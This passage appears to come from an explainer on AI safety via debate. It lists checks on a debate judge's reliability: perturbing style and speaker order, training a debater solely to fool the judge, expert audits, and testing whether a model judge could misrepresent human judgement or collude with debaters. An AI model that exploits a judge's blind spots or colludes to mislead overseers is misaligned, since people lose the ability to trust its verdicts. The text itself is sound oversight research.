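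3. Put the same question to several people who can't talk to each other. If they disagree, a majority vote will help. If they all make the same mistake, it won't, and the developer should keep questions of that kind out of the debate.
4. Compare the judge's accuracy with debate to its accuracy when it sees only the answer. Also check how often it resists Bob when he is wrong.
5. Rewrite one side's text to be longer, more technical or more emphatic without changing the content, and swap the order of the speakers. Any change in the verdict is a weakness that a trained debater can find.
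6. Train a debater only to fool the judge on questions with known answers, then repeat the first check on the questions it steers towards. The developer should do this again during the main training, because the debaters' choice of questions will change.
7. For questions without known answers, compare a sample of verdicts with those of experts who have much more time. This can reveal carelessness and missing knowledge, but not a bias that the experts share.
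8. If a model replaces human judges, compare its verdicts with theirs on new questions from recent debates. Buhl and colleagues also want evidence that it isn't capable of deliberately misrepresenting human judgement, possibly in collusion with the debaters. A judge from a different model family may be less likely to share the debaters' blind spots, though Elasky and colleagues had yet to test this.
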